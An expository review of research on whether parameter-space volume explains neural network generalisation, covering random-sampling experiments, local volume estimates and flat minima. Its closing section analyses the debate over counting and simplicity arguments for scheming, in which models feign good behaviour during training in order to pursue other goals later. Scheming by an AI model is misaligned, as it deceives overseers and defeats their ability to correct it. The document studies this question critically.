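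Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to larger networks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* by combining the Wang-Landau method with molecular dynamics, a way of simulating moving atoms. The network's parameters replace the atoms' positions, and the training loss replaces the energy. Because the simulation uses the gradient of the loss to move, it explores large networks more efficiently than random flips would.

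In the four tasks studied, high-entropy networks, which fill most of the available volume, generally did better on test data at low training loss than networks trained by SGD and similar methods. The version of the paper published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026 adds that the advantage is greater in narrow networks. In one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. This weakens the result as an explanation of modern networks, which are usually very wide.

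*The Grokked Illusion* (2026), a follow-up on modular arithmetic, also found a difference that ordinary test accuracy does not show. After memorising new, noisy examples, high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, dropped to about 75%.

### Random sampling with 30, 300 and 600 images

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with all ten classes equally represented. Their base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 binary weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider version had twice as many hidden units in its fully connected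 part.

For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that makes small gradient updates to real-valued copies of the weights and uses only their signs in the network. The version labelled gradient descent in the table used all the training images at every step, and the SGD version used small batches.

For the base network on MNIST, random sampling reached test accuracies of 28.5%, 66.6% and 75.0% with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%, so the gap shrank from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for all the networks at each training set size.

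| Data and network | Gradient descent minus random sampling | SGD minus random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

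All twelve gaps shrank between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight shrank and four grew: both gaps for the deeper network on MNIST, and the SGD gaps for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. The four increases are no larger than the variation between training runs, so they could be noise. But random sampling did not catch up in any comparison, and it would do so only if the gaps kept shrinking well beyond 600 images.

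A shrinking gap in percentage points can also be misleading, because any two methods that approach 100% accuracy must approach each other. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio was higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on MNIST, but lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Random sampling improves greatly as training sets grow, but the data do not clearly show that optimisation matters less.

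Pakman and colleagues also found that, with more training images, the test accuracies of networks that fit the data clustered more tightly around the most common value. They conclude that optimisation is essential when data are scarce, and that architecture increasingly determines the result as the amount of data grows. This is consistent with the earlier MNIST results, in which the Gaussian process and Adagrad agreed more closely on larger training sets.

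But training set size may not fully explain the conflict. Zhang found an advantage for random sampling with only 40 training points, slightly more than the maximum of 32 that Peleg and Hein used, although the task was different. The studies also selected networks differently. In the comparison with Adam, Zhang required a low training loss and limited the size of the parameters, and Yang and colleagues also report an advantage at low training loss. Peleg and Hein required only that networks classify the training set correctly, by any margin, as did Pakman and colleagues.

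When weights are bounded, requiring a low loss can select different functions from requiring correct answers, even without an optimiser. Suppose the two-input unit's weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the training example is again (1,1) with the label 1. A correct answer requires only a positive weighted sum, and half of the draws that meet this condition compute "x1 or x2". If a low loss requires a sum above 1, both weights must be positive, so all the draws that qualify compute "x1 or x2". The Gaussian-process tests of SGD are closer to the low-loss requirement, since they fix the training outputs near −1 or 1. Part of the disagreement about the volume hypothesis may therefore be about which networks count as fitting the data.

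### Sample size and the charge of tautology

Pakman and colleagues also call the volume hypothesis "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data and the correct answers as well as the training set. In the two-input unit trained on (1,1)→1, half of the fitting volume computes the correct function if that function is "x1 or x2", but only a quarter does if it is "x1".

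The objection is valid because "networks generalise because most fitting networks generalise" leaves the main question unanswered. But for a particular network and task, the hypothesis is a factual claim that can be false, as the results with 30 images show. Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias and the volume of the target function.

That volume also gives an estimate of how much data guess-and-check needs. If the volume is p, a list of random draws written down before seeing any data will probably include the target within a few times 1/p draws. Guess-and-check stops there at the latest, because the target fits any training set with correct labels. It returns a bad function only if one earlier in the list happens to fit the data.

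A function with an error rate above ε fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). With N functions on the list, the chance that any bad one fits is at most N·e^(−εm). Since N is roughly 1/p, this chance becomes small when m exceeds

ln(1/p) / ε

by a modest margin. If p is one in a billion, for example, about 260 examples are enough to make the error at most 10% with 95% confidence. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the calculation, except through its effect on p. A billion draws would be a lot of work, but the amount of data depends only on their logarithm.

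### When a narrow network generated the labels

This reasoning requires a lower limit on p. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) derive one in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* by assuming that a small teacher network produced the labels. Their theorem concerns a larger student network with weights drawn at random from a finite set of values. It assumes that the examples are independent and that the labels are binary and free of errors.

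In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher has width w, the student has width W and depth D, and each weight takes one of q equally likely values, including zero. The student computes the teacher's function if w units in each layer copy the teacher's units and are unaffected by the others. Each copying unit has about W incoming weights. Those from other copying units must match the teacher's weights, and those from the remaining units must be zero. If the student is deeper than the teacher, the extra layers can pass the values on unchanged. The remaining units' incoming weights can take any values, because those units don't affect the output.

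Each layer therefore has about wW weights that must be exactly right, out of W². This gives

p ≥ q^(−wWD), so ln(1/p) ≤ wWD ln q

approximately. For a teacher of width 10 and a student with 5 layers of width 1,000, about 50,000 weights are fixed out of 5 million. With three possible values per weight and a target error of 10%, the formula asks for about 550,000 examples. A count based on all the weights would ask for 55 million.

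The theorem explains how a typical fitting network can generalise with far fewer examples than it has parameters. But it applies only when a narrow network can reproduce the labels, and its guarantee still weakens in proportion to the student's width. It gives no useful guarantee for training sets as small as those in the experiments. The relevant notion of simplicity is also specific to the architecture.

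With continuous weights, the argument breaks down as stated, because the probability of drawing a weight of exactly zero is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this by counting all the networks whose weights are close to those of a copy. Small deviations can grow from layer to layer, so in general their bound also contains the teacher's depth d. For n examples, the error rate is at most about

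wdWD / n

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. An error here means that the network's output differs from the target by more than a fixed tolerance. The bound applies to every teacher that approximates the target closely enough, so the smallest one determines the result, even if nobody knows what it is.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to alter m of the training labels by limited amounts, while still requiring the student to fit all of them. The bound then becomes roughly W(wD + m)d/n. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong and the depth grows suitably with the data, the error is at most about W times that fraction, again up to logarithmic factors. For a network of width 1,000 with 20% of its labels altered, this gives 200, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The result shows that random networks that fit the data can tolerate rare label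 errors, but it does not cover the amount of label noise in the digit experiment described earlier.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simpler system, the volume hypothesis fails in some cases and holds in others. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. The matrix has low rank, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows.

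The learner represents its answer as a product of d matrices,

W = W_d · … · W_2 · W_1

possibly with a nonlinear function applied between them. The number d is the depth, and the size k of the inner matrices is the width. Many choices of the factors fit the measurements, and generalisation means getting the unmeasured combinations of entries right too.

As the width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For example, a learner might know three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. If it models the matrix as a product of two random factors of width k, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms. When k is large, the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. Guess-and-check will therefore return a matrix with three correct entries and a random one.

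The theorem requires an activation function that is linear or otherwise antisymmetric, such as tanh, and a fixed threshold for what counts as fitting. For Gaussian weights, the remaining benefit from the data is at most of order 1/√k. Earlier work proved that gradient descent from a small initialisation recovers the matrix in a case with two factors and no nonlinearity. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first formal proof that guess-and-check can do worse than gradient descent.

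Greater depth has the opposite effect. Each multiplication by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, so after many multiplications one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one. In the 2 × 2 example, rank one forces the fourth entry to be 1, because the rows must be proportional. By the theorem, the probability of a poor result falls in proportion to 1/d. The theorem assumes that there are no nonlinearities, the target has rank one, the weights are Gaussian, the product is rescaled to a fixed size, and the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices.

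Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. The same trends appeared with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that is not antisymmetric. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that guess-and-check took too long.

Differences in the inputs probably explain why the result on width seems to conflict with the MNIST experiments, where the infinitely wide limit predicted SGD well. Each column of the learned matrix is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and no two of these inputs overlap. In a very wide network with an antisymmetric activation, the outputs for such inputs are uncorrelated, so knowing one does not help predict another. Images of digits overlap a great deal, so the Gaussian process can use the training images to make predictions about the test images. The theorem therefore shows that large width can prevent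 randomly sampled networks that fit the data from generalising, but not that it usually does.

The experiments disagree about both width and depth. The table shows how each affected the test performance of random networks that fit the data.

| Study | Greater width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 images | mostly no effect | worse |
| Zhang, spirals | worse | better |
| Pakman and colleagues, up to 600 images | better in five of six comparisons | better in three, worse in three |
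| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation | worse, down to chance | better |

These differences make it hard to extrapolate from any of the studies to large networks, which are both wide and deep. Peleg and Hein suspect that depth would help random sampling too if there were enough training data, but testing this by guess-and-check would take far too many draws.

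## The volume around a single trained network

Nobody can estimate P(f) for a large language model or image classifier by counting random draws, because practically no function comes up twice. Researchers therefore start from a trained network and measure its local volume, the size of the region around it where its loss or behaviour stays nearly the same.

### Poisoned networks

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, asked why training avoids solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. To find such solutions, they "poisoned" the loss with a second set of examples that the network had to get wrong:

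L = (1 − β) × average of −log p(x,y) over the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p(x,y)) over the poison set

Here p(x,y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y for input x, and β sets the weight of the poison set. A large network can make both terms small. Because the two sets come from the same source, a network that gets the poison examples wrong also tends to fail on other new examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe a 2017 forerunner in which Wu and co-authors used an "attack" data set to vary how well networks generalised, and conjectured that solutions that generalise well have much larger basins.

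On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both classified every training image correctly. On a smaller task, Huang and colleagues found poisoned solutions close to every point they checked along the path that SGD took.

They then measured the region around each solution where the training loss stayed below 0.1. From the trained parameters they moved along straight lines in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss crossed the limit. With n parameters, the volume is

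V = ω_n × average of rⁿ

where ω_n is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. On the house numbers, the regions around good solutions were at least 10^10,000 times as large as those around bad ones.

This ratio is less dramatic than it looks, because the radius is raised to the power n. For one network in the paper, which has 269,722 parameters, a radius only 9% larger gives a volume about 10^10,000 times as large. A plausible cause of the difference in radius is that the poisoned networks' class boundaries lay very close to the training points, so a slight change in the parameters put some of those points on the wrong side.

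The comparison also covers only one region at a time, and bad regions could be numerous enough to make up for their small size, since there are 10^10,000 ways to assign ten labels to 10,000 test images. Poisoned networks have to satisfy more conditions than ordinary ones, which might shrink their regions whether the extra labels are right or wrong.

### Regions defined by behaviour

A region of low loss can contain networks that give different answers on new inputs. Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer to define the region by how closely a network's outputs match those of the anchor, the trained network at its centre. They measure the match by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the anchor gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂, … and another network gives them q₁, q₂, …, the divergence is

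KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two networks agree exactly. If the anchor gives one of two labels a probability of 90% and the other network gives it 85%, the divergence is about 0.011 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Scherlis and Belrose average the divergence over many inputs and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats, so a network that differed this much on every input would be just over the limit.

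The KL divergence doesn't require correct labels. Since it is always zero at the anchor, it also works for partly trained networks that haven't reached a minimum of the loss.

### Why the plain estimate is far too small

Scherlis and Belrose started from the method of Huang and colleagues and found that it almost always underestimates the volume, in large networks by millions of orders of magnitude. An ellipsoid shows why. Suppose that half of its n axes have radius 1 and the other half radius 10. It has the same volume as a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of these, √10 or about 3.16. A random direction in a space of many dimensions runs partly along every axis, and the short axes limit how far one can go. The distance R to the edge is nearly always close to the value given by

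1/R² = ½ × 1/1² + ½ × 1/10²

which is about 1.41. The estimate therefore contains 1.41ⁿ where it should contain 3.16ⁿ. With 1,000 parameters it is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵⁰, and with a million parameters by about 10^350,000.

In theory the method gives the right volume on average, but that average depends on extremely rare directions that run almost entirely along the long axes, so a few thousand more samples hardly help. Large overestimates are very unlikely, because the probability that an estimate exceeds the true volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m). The result is therefore a reliable lower bound, and the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the more accurate.

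Scherlis and Belrose use preconditioning to improve the bound. They stretch each random direction towards the flatter parts of the region before measuring the radius, and then correct for having sampled those parts too often. In the ellipsoid, stretching directions ten times as much along the long axes as along the short ones would make every sample give the exact volume.

In a real network the axes are unknown, but the Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter, and low values indicate flat directions. In a network with 4,810 parameters, using these averages raised the volume estimates considerably. The full matrix of curvatures, which would be ideal for an ellipsoid, hardly improved on the plain method, and Scherlis and Belrose are not sure why. They also don't know how far their best estimates fall below the true volumes.

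### Estimates for trained networks

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate that a random draw from the initialisation distribution would land in the anchor's region with a probability of about

1 / 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. The negative logarithm of this probability can serve as a description length, the number of bits needed to specify the network's behaviour to within the limit. It comes to about 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number. So this can't be the shortest description of the model. Training may have moved many weights to values that are very improbable at initialisation, and the true volume may also be much larger than the estimate.

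Scherlis and Belrose also trained ordinary and poisoned versions of a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without preconditioning. The difference appeared on test images and also on clean training images, where the two networks performed equally well. Measuring local volume could therefore reveal poor generalisation without examples of the failures.

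For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. It fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images and its success at getting the poison examples wrong began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison term at first just slowed learning. Local volume generally falls as a network learns, and in Pythia it dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. A large volume can therefore mean that a network has learned little, so volumes can be used to compare generalisation only when both networks fit the training data equally well.

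### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, looks at how the volume changes as the limit tightens. Let V(c) be the volume of the points near a minimum whose loss is at most c above the minimum. As c approaches zero,

V(c) ~ c^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give two examples with two parameters:

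- If the loss is w1² + w2², the region is a disc with area πc, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w1²·w2⁴, it stays at zero whenever either weight is zero. The area shrinks only as c^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

Making the limit 10,000 times as strict divides the area by 10,000 for the disc but by only 10 in the other case.

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters, however strong the curvature. Neural networks usually have many directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the outputs, and these lower λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that such a network may be far more compressible than you would expect from its number of parameters.

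Unlike local volume, λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of the parameters' coordinates. It also helps to determine which solution a Bayesian learner prefers as data accumulate. With n training examples and an average loss L, the posterior weight of the region around a solution is roughly

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ)

Suppose two solutions fit equally well and have coefficients of 10 and 12. With 100,000 examples, the posterior favours the first by about 10¹⁰ to 1. If the second solution's loss is instead lower by 0.0001, its posterior weight grows by a factor of only e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a million examples, the same difference in loss contributes a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, which exceeds the factor of 10¹² that the first solution gains from its lower coefficient. More data can therefore shift the preference from a simpler solution to a slightly more accurate one.

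The forum post *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* argues that researchers who ask about basin volume really want to know this scaling. But λ leaves out the constant in front of c^λ, which can determine which region is larger in a large network. If one region's volume is 10^(−1,000)·c² and another's is c³, the first has the lower λ but is larger only when c is below 10^(−1,000). *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* similarly warns that, with finite data, the theory's approximation can be wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

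Lau and colleagues estimate λ by running Langevin dynamics near the trained network and measuring how much the loss rises. Their estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters and no nonlinear units, for which the exact values are known. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower λ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

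Scherlis and Belrose found that volume in Pythia scaled as the limit on the cost function raised to the power of half the number of parameters, as it would if the function curved upwards in every direction. Other researchers had found local learning coefficients much lower than this. Scherlis and Belrose think the difference comes from measuring behaviour instead of loss, or from using a Gaussian measure, which reduces the contribution of flat directions.

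### Flat and sharp minima

The idea that networks in large regions generalise better is older than the volume hypothesis. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed it in 1997 for flat minima, where the loss rises more slowly in the surrounding parameter space than it does around sharp minima. A network at a flat minimum still works when its parameters are rounded, so it has a short description.

A good deal of evidence supports the idea. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that in a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures, those based on sharpness best predicted generalisation. But ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry, so a minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function.

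Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, compared how well flatness and P(f) predict test accuracy, estimating P(f) with the Gaussian process described earlier. They produced networks of varying quality by adding mislabelled examples to the training set. With SGD, flatness predicted test accuracy only loosely. In fully connected networks the correlation could break down with Adam or with Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, while log P(f) remained a good predictor. They then trained one network for another 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) after it had fitted the training set. Flatness, a local measurement, increased even though the function and its P(f) stayed the same.

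In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) tested whether the largest regions also generalise best. They trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured the region around each network using the loss on the same small training set. On MNIST, for instance, when they used the loss on 60 images, networks trained on only those 60 had much larger regions than networks trained on all 60,000. But their test accuracy was about 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the networks trained on the full set.

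This supports the claim that training favours large regions, since training on the small set never found the smaller regions that generalise better. But it contradicts the claim that the largest regions generalise best. Fan and colleagues suggest that adding data shrinks the regions that were largest, until a solution that was relatively sharp has the largest region left.

Their results also suggest that fitting additional examples does not fully explain why poisoned networks have small regions. Correctly labelled examples shrank the regions too, but the same number of wrongly labelled ones shrank them more.

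Flatter solutions tended to generalise better when the training set was held fixed. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the highest loss near the current parameters, gave larger regions and slightly better accuracy.

Fan and colleagues found exceptions in two smaller tasks, separating points on a spiral and doing arithmetic modulo 97. With enough training data, training sometimes found smaller regions than those of networks trained on even more data. They argue that many small regions could together hold more volume than a few large ones. That is possible, but the argument makes the volume hypothesis harder to refute because nobody has counted the regions.

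The arithmetic task also shows grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and generalises only much later. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, while test accuracy rose sharply and the local volume shrank steadily. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that networks become algorithmically simpler during grokking. If so, the simpler solution had the smaller local volume here, which means that simpler solutions do not always have larger local volumes.

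Fan and colleagues estimated these volumes using the plain method with 500 directions, which can rank volumes in the wrong order. For the earlier ellipsoid, the method gives an effective radius of 1.41 instead of the true 3.16, so a ball of radius 2 would appear larger than the ellipsoid even though the ball is much smaller. They argue that the differences they found on images are too large for such errors to matter. Scherlis and Belrose's results on poisoned networks give this argument some support, since preconditioning did not change the order there. But Fan and colleagues did not use preconditioning, and the region around a grokked network may have a very different shape from the region around a network that has only memorised its examples.

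### From local volume to the chance of arrival

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two versions of the volume hypothesis. According to the strong version, training draws parameters from the Bayesian posterior, whose density is proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−L(θ)), where ρ is the initialisation density and L the loss. The optimiser would then be equally likely to reach any two solutions with the same loss and initial density.

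Langevin dynamics would sample from the posterior in the long run, but Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training real networks does. Gradient descent gives the wrong distribution even around a single minimum. Suppose the loss is ½(w1² + 4w2²) and both weights start with a standard deviation of 1. With very small steps, the standard deviations after time t are e^(−t) and e^(−4t), which at t = 2 are about 0.14 and 0.0003. In the posterior they would be 0.71 and 0.45. The spread shrinks much faster in the steep direction, and it keeps shrinking in both. Noise of equal strength in all directions would correct this, but SGD's noise tends to be stronger in steep directions.

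The basin version applies only between regions. It holds that the probability of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to the initial probability of the larger neighbourhood that contains it. For two low-loss regions A and B, Scherlis and Belrose separate the contributions of volume and training:

P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (mean density in A / mean density in B)

The density is the factor by which training has changed the probability of being at a point, compared with initialisation. Volume matters more than density if the volume ratio is further from 1 than the density ratio.

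In the two-input unit, the function with the larger volume was the less likely result. When training on (1,1)→1 stopped at the first correct answer, "x1 or x2" had probability 1/4 and "x1" had 3/8. The "x1 or x2" region has twice the volume of the "x1" region, but its average density after training was only a third as high, because training tripled the density in the "x1" region and left the other unchanged. In a large network the volume ratio may be astronomically greater, but the densities may differ by as large a factor, and the local-volume experiments did not measure them.

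Local volume also doesn't give P(f), because it covers only the region around the anchor. Reordering hidden units produces copies of this region elsewhere, but these matter little when comparing two networks with the same architecture, because they multiply both volumes by about the same factor. Apart from these copies, one function could still be computed in far more separate regions than another.

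Finding the chance that training arrives at a particular behaviour would require measuring the set of starting parameters that lead to it. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring this set by tracking how small changes in the initial parameters alter the final ones.

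## Whether volume can say which goal is learned

Knowing P(f) exactly for every function would not be enough to tell which goal a network is likely to learn. We would also have to decide which functions count as pursuing each goal, and then add up their volumes.

### The probability of a goal

Let G be the set of functions that pursue some goal. Under guess-and-check with the training set S, the probability of that goal is

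P_B(G|S) = (total volume of the functions in G that fit S) / (total volume of all functions that fit S)

This is the sum of P_B(f|S) over the functions in G. For ordinary training, P_OPT(G|S) is the sum of P_OPT(f|S) over the same set.

Suppose that only one of the functions that fit the training data pursues the intended goal, and that its parameter-space volume is 2¹² (4,096) times that of each of the others.

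| Number of rivals | Intended function's share of the functions | Intended function's share of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 80% |
| 4,096 | 0.02% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 4% |

The intended goal's chance of being learned depends on both the number of rival functions and their volumes, as in the earlier calculation of how much volume each level of complexity holds. Counting functions alone would give the intended goal almost no chance in any row, while looking only for the largest function would predict that it wins every time. Its chance also depends on how many functions correspond to it. If there were 25 of them, each with the larger volume, their combined share against 100,000 rivals would be 51% instead of 4%.

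### Counting and simplicity arguments for scheming

Most of the debate about volume and goals concerns scheming. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks whether training will produce schemers, models that behave well in training because this helps them gain power later for some other purpose. Belrose and Pope (2024) quote his counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* and then attack it. Carlsmith's argument runs as follows.

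1. To get high reward without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, as long as they concern what happens after the episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. Behaving well now would help with almost any of them.
3. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that get high reward.
4. So, other things equal, SGD will probably select a schemer.

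Carlsmith calls this the strict version. In terms of the formula, it counts the members of G and leaves out their volumes. He told Belrose and Pope that he finds a "hazy" version more compelling. In that version, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He concedes that this argument is "not especially principled".

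Carlsmith also examines an argument from simplicity. If training favours simple goals and a schemer can have almost any goal, training can produce a schemer with the simplest goal available. A non-schemer needs whatever goal the task requires, which may be more complicated. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of a program that does what the network does. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses, because this avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language.

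By his estimates, the schemer's advantage is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. A schemer would save less than that, because it also has to understand honesty and reward to play along with its training. A model that pursues honesty needs extra parameters only to point to the concept it already has. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to label each one. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

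Measuring the saving as a share of the total makes sense if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing. If simplicity matters because of volume, the relevant measure is the absolute number of bits saved. Under Levin's theorem for idealised computers, each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability, however large the machine is. If the same held for networks, a saving of 50 bits would multiply the volume by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

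But then every bit needed for additional machinery would count just as heavily. A schemer has to work out when to behave well and when to stop. If that took 60 extra bits, the 50-bit advantage would become a 10-bit disadvantage, a factor of about 1,000. Nobody has measured either number, and the bound for real networks is only an upper limit with unknown constants, so the simplicity argument does not currently favour either side.

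### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning "proves" that neural networks cannot generalise. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but a network that overfits can give almost any output on that data. The argument would then imply that there are "more" networks that overfit, so SGD should select one.

Belrose and Pope's example is the addition of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. In the experiment they cite, the training set had 992 problems. About 3 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right, and practically none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right. Yet trained networks generalise on this task. The parody also implies that wider networks, which can express more functions, should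 generalise worse. Belrose and Pope say that they usually generalise better and never worse, provided that the initial weights and step sizes are scaled to suit the width.

This is a decisive objection to counting functions as if they were equally likely. It also agrees with the volume measurements, in which the most common functions of seven binary inputs were many orders of magnitude more probable than the average function.

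Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we list the outcomes. If we list the orientations of a falling die by its angles of rotation, we will predict that it often comes to rest on a corner. If we list only "it happens" and "it doesn't", we will give every event a probability of 50%. Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle is invalid in general, and put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

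That figure doesn't follow from the objection, because refuting an argument for a high probability does not show that the probability is low. Belrose and Pope give other reasons to expect little scheming, but none of them supports a specific number.

They also parody the simplicity argument by arguing that SGD should prefer overfitting, because an overfitting network could output a constant everywhere outside the training set, which is very simple. This parallel is weaker, because a function that adds correctly on 992 problems and outputs a constant on all others has to encode which problems are the exceptions. If those problems were picked at random from the 100 million, specifying them would take about 18,000 bits, far more than a rule for addition. A schemer doesn't need such a list, since it can work out what its trainers want in each case and do that.

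### Counting programs or parameters

Hubinger replied in the comments that a sound counting argument counts programs or parameter settings, never functions. In the talk discussed earlier, he had estimated simplicity by asking how many models each class contains, and some of his critics took "models" to mean functions.

He illustrated the difference with data points that lie on a straight line. Many programs memorise the points, since a memorising program can do anything elsewhere. Many programs also learn the line, even though the line is a single function, because one can take the shortest such program and add code that does nothing.

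For illustration, suppose that every program is 100 bits long. The line needs 20 particular bits, and the other 80 have no effect, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute it. Memorising the points takes 60 bits, and the other 40 determine the answers everywhere else, which gives 2⁴⁰ different functions with one program each. Although the line is only one function, it has 2⁴⁰ times as many programs as all the memorising functions combined.

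Replacing programs with parameter settings, weighted by the initialisation distribution, gives the definition of volume. The corrected argument avoids the parody, since it can predict that networks generalise. But it needs the new premise that schemers take up more of the parameter space than models with the intended goal. A reply in the same thread pointed out that this is an empirical claim that could easily be false. It is clear why there might be more schemers when counting functions, but nobody can say whether they take up more of the parameter space without measuring it.

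Hubinger accepts that we don't understand the parameter space well enough to apply the argument to it directly. His versions use simpler stand-ins, such as programs or circuits, which his opponents consider irrelevant to gradient descent. When one of them suggested the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks, he agreed that this was the kind of prior he had in mind. He added that the difficulty is connecting such low-level properties to high-level ones like deception.

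### Goals that training data cannot exclude

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments on Belrose and Pope's post that counting and simplicity are the same argument. In the counting version, the list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than the single entry "the goal is helpfulness". In the simplicity version, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and random bits can fill in the rest.

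In Carlsmith's example, specifying helpfulness fixes all 50 bits of the label, while accepting any goal fixes none. Counting the possible settings therefore gives the same odds against helpfulness as counting the bits that have to be right, 2⁵⁰ to 1. The two counts agree only because every setting is equally likely and produces a capable model that does well in training.

Byrnes defends the second condition. He argues that for a model that understands its situation, every goal is compatible with the training data, because giving the right answers during training is the best way to serve any goal. Overfitting is different because more training data can exclude the functions that overfit. In the invented case with 100,000 rivals, if each additional training example excludes half of the remaining rivals, about 98 are left after ten examples, and the intended function's share of the volume rises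 from 4% to 98%. If the rivals are all schemers, the ten examples exclude none of them and the share stays at 4%.

The success of trained networks on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence against scheming, because a schemer would pass those tests too. It isn't evidence for scheming either. The calculation assumes a certain volume for schemers, which is the quantity in dispute.

One objection is that deception is harder than honesty and needs long-term planning, so networks capable of it should be rare. Byrnes agrees that randomly initialised networks lack these abilities, but replies that the question is about powerful AI, so anyone who asks it already assumes that training has produced them. This is reasonable if training is equivalent to sampling, because sampling has no order of events. In real training, a network might settle into a goal before it can plan any deception, and P_B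 does not account for that order. Byrnes also accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of catastrophe if scheming is not a realistic possibility for other reasons.

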